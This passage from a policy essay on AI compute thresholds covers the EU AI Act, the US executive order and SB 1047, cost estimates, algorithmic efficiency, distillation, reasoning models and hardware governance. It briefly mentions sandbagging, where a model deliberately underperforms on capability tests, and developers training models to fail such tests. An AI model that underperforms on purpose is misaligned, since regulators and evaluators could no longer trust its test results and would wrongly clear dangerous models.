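which is below both thresholds. Someone who put in all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that the model was above the EU's threshold. The arithmetic is easy, but an outsider needs to know something about the model's design to do it properly.

The EU's AI Act relies on this kind of forecast. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) on the planning that training requires, including allocating computing resources in advance. Under the Act, providers should therefore know that they will pass the threshold before they finish the model.

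### Checking the figure from outside

A second way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran and by the operations each chip completed per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, which would complete 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Another of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That comes to about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, roughly half of the H100's rated speed in the number format that developers commonly use.

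Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so they hold most of the data needed to calculate training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), a paper by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues from the Institute for Law & AI, presents these records as a way for regulators to check what developers report. A cloud company could confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data. Checking a claim about a model's abilities requires access to the model itself, which developers have been reluctant to give outsiders. However, no cloud company can confirm the total for a developer that uses its own data centre, and there is no agreed standard for what the total should include.

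Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A company that wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities might choose a favourable test or train the model to do badly on it, without losing much of the model's value. If it uses less compute with the same methods, it gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler count better methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That seems fair to the developer, but it still leaves a capable model below the regulator's threshold.

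### What 10^25 and 10^26 cost

Compute costs money, so a high threshold leaves out most universities, hobbyists and small companies without any separate exemption. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed that an H100 chip could perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a fast, low-precision format, that training would achieve 40% of that speed, and that a chip cost $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take 3.47 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the estimates to about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26.

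Other estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions. Heim and Koessler estimate $7 million and $70 million, but they don't account for failures and they use a rental price that they call optimistic. The European Commission estimates that reaching 10^25 costs tens of millions of euros. Clark's figures would roughly double, and come close to the Commission's, if the chips ran in a more precise format at half the speed.

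These sums cover little more than the final training run. Pistillo and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. They cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for its training, which would cost about $22 million at Clark's prices. Salaries, experiments and older, less efficient chips could account for much of the difference. A developer near the threshold therefore usually has more money than the price of its training run suggests.

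Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, prices would have fallen by a factor of about 2.5 between March 2024, when Clark was writing, and December 2026. Clark's totals would then be around $4 million for 10^25 operations and $42 million for 10^26. This is a projection, and rental prices also move with demand. At $4 million, though, a modestly funded start-up could reach the EU's threshold, so the argument that small actors stay out is now much stronger for the American threshold than for the European one.

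### How compute compares with other measures

Heim and Koessler also score eleven possible measures on their six properties and on how often a threshold would need updating. The table gives their scores on the six properties for five of the measures.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Known before training | Open to outside checks | Tracks cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
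| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

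The scores are a "first-pass ranking", based on the judgement of two researchers who favour compute thresholds. Even so, the researchers give compute only a medium score for tracking risk, behind capability tests and direct estimates of risk. Compute does best on the practical properties. Someone who cared most about accuracy and could wait until the model was finished might use the same table to argue for capability tests.

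Parameters are as easy to count as operations, but their number is a less informative measure of a model. DeepSeek-V3 has far more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, yet DeepSeek trained it with less than a tenth of the compute. A threshold of 500 billion parameters would have covered DeepSeek-V3 but not the Llama model. Developers can also remove parameters after training without greatly reducing a model's abilities.

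User numbers are a good guide to how much harm an accident could do, because a fault in a popular model affects more people. They don't help with risks that arise before release, such as theft of the model or harm during testing. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest adding a user threshold to a compute threshold, so that the law covers the most widely used models as well as those trained with the most compute.

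Capability tests come much closer than training compute to measuring what lawmakers worry about, but they can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Small changes in a question's wording can also change the result. Pistillo and colleagues add that nobody has settled which tests to use or when to run them, and that the timing matters because later fine-tuning can change what a model can do. If a law depended on test scores alone, two competent evaluators could disagree about whether it applied to a model.

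### Where the two numbers came from

People were already discussing compute thresholds when governments took up the idea in 2023. In April, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee that companies should report training runs above 10^27 operations. Jeff Alstott, also of RAND, proposed 10^26 to another subcommittee that year. In May, OpenAI proposed that governance of superintelligence start from a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft suggested that compute might be the best option then available.

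President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Companies had to tell the government about planned or current work on models above that threshold, how they protected those models, and what they found in red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences, the threshold was only 10^23. The 10^26 threshold was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, and no known model had reached it at the time, so the order was a way to get advance notice of the next generation of models. Heim and Koessler found that no company had officially reported such a model by July 2024. By the time the order was revoked in January 2025, the same threshold had also appeared in California's SB 1047.

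The EU settled on its training-compute threshold in the last weeks of negotiations over the AI Act. Pistillo and colleagues infer from a November 2023 press report that an earlier proposal may have been higher than 10^26. By 7 December, a compromise text automatically classed models above 10^25 as "systemic", according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). Commission officials said soon afterwards that the figure was meant to capture the frontier models of the day. They also said lawmakers had not discussed whether it covered any existing model, such as GPT-4 or Gemini, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a news report on their briefing.

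Observers disagreed about how many models the EU's threshold would catch. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, called it too high, since only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded it. Fortune (2023) reported that experts thought only GPT-4 would qualify automatically. Three months later, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, because many had already spent over $10 million on a training run. Hacker was describing the 2023 market, and Clark was right about how it would change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

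### How much evidence was there for either number?

Nobody derived the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations from a measurement of danger. A scaling law is a smooth curve, with no point that marks where models become hazardous. Proposals from 2023 ranged from 10^24 operations, above which two researchers wanted a moratorium on training, to 10^27, for a duty to report. This thousandfold range partly reflects how much the measures differed in severity, but also how little anyone knew about where the danger would begin.

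The evidence that did exist concerned particular models. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, defended the 10^26 threshold by saying it excluded models that developers' tests had already shown to be unable to cause critical harm. That is a reason not to set the threshold lower, but it doesn't show that a model at 10^26 is dangerous or that one at 9 × 10^25 is safe. Heim and Koessler see the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 as more cautious. Some models between 10^25 and 10^26 arguably showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and a government might want to verify their developers' reassurances.

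The other consideration in setting a threshold was regulators' workload. Pistillo and colleagues report that two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and that more than 200 had done so by the time they wrote. Under a threshold at that level, regulators would have had to deal with a great many models that had not posed extreme risks.

KSL's 2024 news story *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit arm, as finding "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, replied that the threshold was generally agreed to be the best measure available, and that its flaws were a poor argument for doing nothing. Hooker's criticism is persuasive against the exact numbers but weaker against the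 general idea, since scaling laws do support a connection between compute and capability. The remaining disagreement is about how much a law should rely on that connection. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* makes only a modest claim for training compute, describing it as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and 10^25 as an initial threshold.

### Compute decides who is tested, and tests decide the rest

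When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. Supporters of compute thresholds answer that a law can use both. A developer that expects to pass the threshold first notifies the regulator and tests its model for dangerous abilities. The results then determine which restrictions apply, if any. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, asked what would happen if 10^26 was the size of model needed to cure cancer. Under this design, the developer would test the model and, if the results were reassuring, release it.

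Heim and Koessler base the design on the principle that regulators should use a crude measure to impose only light duties that they can later withdraw, and should have a better measure before imposing burdensome and lasting ones. They make an exception for a few precautions, above all security, because a developer must protect a model against theft before test results are available. The developer should be able to relax those precautions if the tests show that they were unnecessary. Environmental regulators in the United States work similarly. They first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and study the ecological risk in detail only if it does.

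The alternative to a compute threshold is to test every model. Transformer's article argues that this would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no such risk, and that many start-ups could not afford the tests, though large companies could. If a whole generation of models above the threshold proved harmless, the regulator could raise the threshold.

Existing laws follow this design only in part. The 2023 executive order came close, since it required reports and left any restrictions for later. In the EU, a provider has all the duties until it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception. In California, the laboratory with no revenue would exceed the compute threshold but would not have to carry out the risk assessment that the threshold is meant to trigger in Heim and Koessler's scheme.

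The two-stage design is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, because those models only have to go through a round of testing. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to test. Transformer's article concedes that testing everything might catch some of these, and suggests also covering models that match the abilities of those above the threshold. The Commission's power to designate individual models serves a similar purpose, but it only helps if someone notices the model.

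The second stage, testing, can also fail. A developer might choose lenient tests, or a model might deliberately perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon takes rare expertise and sometimes secret information. If the tests are poor, a regulator with a well-chosen compute threshold would find the right models but wrongly clear some of them.

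## How far has training compute come apart from capability and risk?

Compute is expensive, so developers have a strong reason to get the same ability from less of it, which weakens the link between training compute and ability. Dean Ball made this point in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the year before he and Ramakrishnan wrote about entity-based regulation. The post contrasts compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. Most banks won't shrink just to escape the rules, because companies generally want to grow. AI developers already want to use less compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

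Ball disliked both of the ways he saw for a legislature to maintain such a threshold. It could keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, but then the law would cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones would soon build equally capable models with less compute. Or it could leave the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the law would in time cover much of the industry. The first problem matters more the faster the compute needed for a given ability falls.

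### The same ability for less compute

Better training methods and better data let a developer reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. Researchers call this gain algorithmic efficiency, although much of it comes from data. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. Their 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives almost the same range, a two- to sixfold efficiency gain per year, also from a 2024 study.

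Suppose that a certain ability takes 10^26 operations today. If the requirement halves every h months, then after t months it is

C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/h).

If the compute needed for an ability halves every h months, it falls from 10^26 to 10^25 operations after t months, where 2^(t/h) = 10, so t = h × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 × h. With a halving time of 8.4 months, that takes about 28 months, so an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take 10^25 in about May 2028. Abilities just above a threshold drop below it much sooner. For example, one that takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations would fall below the American threshold of 10^26 in about five months.

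Some recent estimates put the decline much faster. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, the author's best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

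| Estimate | Halving time | Time for a 10^26 ability to cost 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 28 months (15 to 48) |
| Epoch AI | 3.6 months (2.1 to 12) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| MIRI | 2 months | Just under 7 months |

These rates are all rough. The Epoch AI post shows that published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy for tracking long-run progress. MIRI's figure also depends on weights chosen by judgement. Writing any of these rates into a statute would be unwise, but even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for a given ability falls from the American threshold to the European one within four years.

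Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the largest training runs keep growing. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the first developer to reach a new ability will often be well above the threshold. If that developer used 10^27 operations, the times in the table also show how long it would take for the compute needed to fall below 10^26. At the middle estimates, this would give one to two years to a government that mainly wants warning of new dangers, but it would only delay the problem for a government that wants to keep the ability from unregulated developers.

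Smaller developers may also gain less from new methods than these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations one at a time at small scale. They could account for an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold, whereas an earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Much of the gap seems to come from methods that help more as compute grows. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues, the companies with the most compute will get the largest gains. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, one hundred-millionth of the American threshold.

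Better data is easier for small developers to use. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. For training runs of 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, which is slower than the central estimates in the table. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can store a lot of low-quality text along with the useful text.

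### What OpenAI's loss figures add

Most efficiency estimates use data from before 2026, and progress has since sped up in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

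This finding is about loss over time and doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Under the simple scaling law L = a × C^(−b), if a and b stay the same, loss falls seven times as fast only if the yearly growth factor of compute is raised to the seventh power. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would have had to grow about 78,000-fold a year instead. That is impossible, so better methods would have to explain most of the change. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be about 17-fold, and more compute could explain a good part of the change.

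The earlier growth may have been slow. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 the company may have applied two years of accumulated research at once while also catching up on compute. If so, the sevenfold figure partly reflects a one-time jump.

The measurement also has weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape results from how OpenAI measured loss, and that OpenAI concedes its sample of code is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability do not show the same break. METR's researchers suggest this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs, which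 pretraining loss does not measure. Legislators can take the figures as a warning that efficiency may now be improving faster than the estimate from 2012–2023 data, but the figures do not establish a new halving time.

### Small models made from large ones

Distillation saves compute because the "teacher" model has already extracted patterns from a huge amount of raw text, so the smaller "student" doesn't have to repeat much of that work. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI's post on software progress. At the same ratio, training the student of a 10^26-operation model would take 3 × 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds. DistilBERT's teacher was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for the largest models.

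Developers have other ways to reuse a finished model. Ball's 2024 post describes how Sakana AI, a Japanese company, merged open-source models into one that scored higher on benchmarks than either original. Merging requires very little compute because it doesn't involve training a model from scratch. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other methods, including fine-tuning a smaller model, building on parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model. All of these can keep a capable model below a compute threshold unless the counting rules include the compute used to train the original models.

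Small models have improved very quickly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the least training compute with which any model reached a fixed, rather low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Between early 2023 and early 2025, this minimum fell fiftyfold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Teacher models are one of several causes, along with better data and engineering, and the study does not measure their effects separately.

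A student model needs a teacher, so somebody must usually have trained a large model first. Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably argue that a threshold still provides information, because the teacher's developer will have tested the teacher and the regulator will know roughly what its students can do. But the threshold does little to control the student. The student's developer would have no duties under a compute test, and might leave out the teacher's safety training or publish the parameters for anyone to use.

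### Reasoning models and inference compute

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, which SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* treats as the start of a new era. That model and the smaller o1-mini were the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer and so use more inference compute on each question. After pretraining, developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers.

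Progress sped up after those two models. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines benchmark results, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

Much of this progress came without better pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's analysis.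 Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These comparisons, sometimes cited against compute thresholds, are stronger evidence against thresholds based on loss. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Training compute can include reinforcement learning. California's Act, for instance, counts later training by the same developer, so o3 might have a higher legal total than GPT-4o despite their similar losses. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of hardware once developers scale it up. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could sustain its growth for only one or two years before reaching the limits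 of their infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Since developers publish little about the compute they use after pretraining, outsiders can't tell how well the total would track capability.

Inference compute is a bigger problem for the laws, because none of the training thresholds counts it. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or makes many attempts. The developer does not always decide how much inference compute a model uses, because customers can often pay for more and anyone who has downloaded a model can run it for as long as they like.

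Answering a single hard question takes little compute compared with training a model. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it produces, so DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. A thousand attempts at one question, at 100,000 tokens each, would take 7.4 × 10^18 operations, or about 1/450,000 of the 3.3 × 10^24 used to train the model. A company that offered this service to millions of customers would need a great many chips, which supports the view that compute still matters, but a person who wanted one dangerous answer would need far fewer.

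### Several models and tools working together

A threshold applied to each model separately also doesn't account for systems that combine models. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it call tools, keep notes and repeat steps until it has finished a task. The scaffold may also hand parts of the task to other models. Ansari argues that a scaffold can turn a model of modest ability into a powerful agent. Suppose a company trains ten specialised models with 2 × 10^25 operations each and makes them work together. Training the whole system takes 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold, but each model is below it.

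Adding an old algorithm can improve an AI system's results without a larger model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Ball's post, researchers then added Wu's Method, a geometric theorem-proving algorithm, and the combination solved 27, enough to beat human gold medallists.

This example concerns one narrow kind of problem, and there is much less evidence on systems of small models than on distillation or reasoning. People can also build scaffolds around the strongest models, so the developer with the most compute may well keep its lead. But a fixed threshold does not measure that lead, and if scaffolds improve every model, some models below the threshold will gain abilities that once required a model above it.

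### Risks that come from data and use

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability could be a poor predictor of harm. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, challenges the assumptions that training compute determines capability and that capability determines risk. It contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight, which has a clear and well-established relationship to harm. Cohere sells language models to businesses, so it has a stake in whether regulators adopt compute thresholds.

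Cohere disputes the first assumption by citing small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) outperformed Falcon 180B (180 billion), and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM (176 billion). But these examples compare parameters rather than compute, and some of the larger models were older. They show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but compute could still make a considerable difference among models of the same generation.

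The argument that training compute is a poor measure of risk is stronger. Cohere says risk depends on a model's training data, the setting in which people use it and its developer's safety work. Two copies of the same model took the same compute to train, but one might run behind a company's filters while anyone can download and alter the other. A small model trained on biological sequences could be more relevant to weapons than a large one trained on novels. The 2023 executive order allowed for this by setting a much lower compute threshold for biological models.

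Hooker goes further and argues, in Ansari's summary, that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor always in the same direction. Heim and Koessler would accept much of this, since they also call compute a crude proxy and want other rules for harms that do not depend on scale. They disagree with Hooker mainly about catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A model probably has to be very capable before its data or its users can make it catastrophic in these ways, and compute still helps to identify the models that might be that dangerous. But it is close to useless for deciding who should have duties concerning discrimination, fraud or bad medical advice.

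### Does compute still identify the leading developers?

Ranking models by training compute might work badly but still identify the companies that build the best ones. The best evidence for this comes from Mertens and colleagues, who compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute, release period and developer. Other things being equal, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

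Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the major developers. Two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turned compute into performance. Someone who knew only the training compute of two models would therefore often be wrong about which was better. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They estimate that GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the study period, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best at the beginning. That factor is very uncertain because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size.

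GPT-4.5 fits the defence poorly, since it scored below both o3 and the earlier o1 on Anthropic's index. A different test would have identified a different frontier model. Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out long reasoning at inference and does not capture reinforcement learning well. Their result is convincing for ordinary pretrained models up to early 2025, but less so for later models. Ansari argues that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier, while Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still describes progress as dominated by scale. Both can be right, because reasoning and scaffolds explain many differences between one leading model and the next, but all the leading models may still come from companies that can afford enormous training runs.

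How models rank matters less under the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, in which one large model brings the whole company under regulation. OpenAI trained both GPT-4.5 and o3, so its duties could extend to both. Under a model-by-model rule, each would be covered only if it passed the threshold itself.

DeepSeek is a harder case because a compute threshold would have covered the leading companies but missed DeepSeek, which was only months behind them. Its V3 model was below even the EU's threshold. In December 2024, V3 scored 94.1 in SemiAnalysis's comparison, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 matched o1 about four months after o1-preview appeared, at what Epoch AI presumes was a fraction of the development cost.

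## Should the owners of chips and data centres be regulated as such?

DeepSeek's V3 was below both training thresholds, but training it would still have occupied about 1,600 Nvidia H100 chips for two months, assuming they ran at 40% of their rated capacity. A legislature could therefore put duties on whoever owns or controls enough hardware, no matter who trains a model on it. Such a rule would also cover the computing used to run models, which the training thresholds leave out.

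The owner of a data centre is often a different company from the AI developer, which limits what a law can sensibly require of the owner. An owner usually can't test its customers' models or decide how to release them.

### Why hardware is a practical point of control

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. A large training run needs buildings and electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count operations. A finished model, by contrast, is a file that anyone with access can copy.

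Few companies make the hardware, as the positions of TSMC and ASML described earlier show. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares this with nuclear technology. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

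Large data centres are also hard to hide. Researchers measure their computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and typically has tall cooling towers. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and capital costs of $35 billion. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the company is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online.

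Chip sales leave records too. Epoch AI has used company disclosures and analysts' estimates to trace most of the world's AI chips to their buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million. Much of the rest belongs to smaller companies that a government with access to sales records could probably identify, but the owners of perhaps a million chips would remain unknown.

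### Who owns the computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. Chinese companies owned between 5% and 6%, excluding smuggled chips and any they rent abroad. A law that covered only the five American companies would reach most of the world's AI hardware.

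Regulating companies because they own chips and data centres would miss some of the most important developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied frontier developers, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half in total. Google devotes about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. These estimates are rough, particularly for Google and Meta, but the gap between owning and using compute is too large to be a measurement error.

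Even "owner" needs a definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, recognised in guidance on an earlier export rule that one company may own the building, another the chips and a third the right to use them, while others provide security. It asked the owner of the chips to apply for authorisation. Joint ventures make ownership harder still to define. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors partly own some of the data centres it attributes to a single technology company. A law that used the words "own or control", and counted long leases as control, would avoid most of these difficulties. It would also cover a developer that rents a whole data centre.

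### Thresholds in operations per second

A hardware threshold measures how fast a group of chips could work, in FLOP/s. Suppose that *n* chips, each rated at *r* operations a second, run for *t* seconds and achieve a share *u* of their rated speed. They complete

C = n × r × u × t

operations. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s, and 40% is a reasonable value for *u* in a large training run.

The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. The network condition matters because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just large enough to report would complete 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold for training runs, in about 29 days.

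The same formula gives the time that other clusters would need.

| H100s | Rated speed (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

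A hardware threshold misses a developer that trains for longer on fewer chips. A developer with 50,000 H100s would be well below a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s but could still reach 10^26 operations in two months. The threshold does cover a company that has enough chips for a frontier model but hasn't yet decided to train one.

The number of chips that a computing threshold covers depends on the number format. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s could mean 100,000 H100s or 50,000. US export rules avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 scores about 16,000 in either format. Whatever the unit, a fixed threshold will cover clusters with fewer and fewer chips as chips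 get faster, and those clusters may by then belong to ordinary companies.

### What owners could have to do

The lightest duty is to report a large cluster. Under the 2023 order, companies would have had to tell the government where such clusters were and how powerful they were. Reporting is a small burden for owners, and it lets officials know where someone could train a frontier model, though not whether anyone is doing so.

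Cloud companies could also be required to identify their customers, as banks are. For a large order, the company would find out who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. The 2023 order provided for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. A proposal by Egan and Heim would add a running count of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, H100s at 40% utilisation would reach it after 69 million chip-hours, and a warning at half the threshold would come after about 35 million.

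To comply with a duty to report large training runs, a cloud company must be able to tell training apart from other work. In one set of experiments, software that used only signals such as power use, network traffic and memory activity recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when customers spread training over several cloud companies.

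Governments could go further and license facilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance, to let them import American chips more quickly. The same procedure could make good security a condition of operating a large data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests detailed, anonymised usage reports to auditors, and eventually inspections. An auditor might also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip didn't return the solution in time, it might be in use for an undeclared training run.

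Chip tracking would use a unique number and a register of owners to follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. Random audits could check the register. Meters inside the chips could also count operations. H100s already contain counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, such meters would be common in late 2031 at the earliest.

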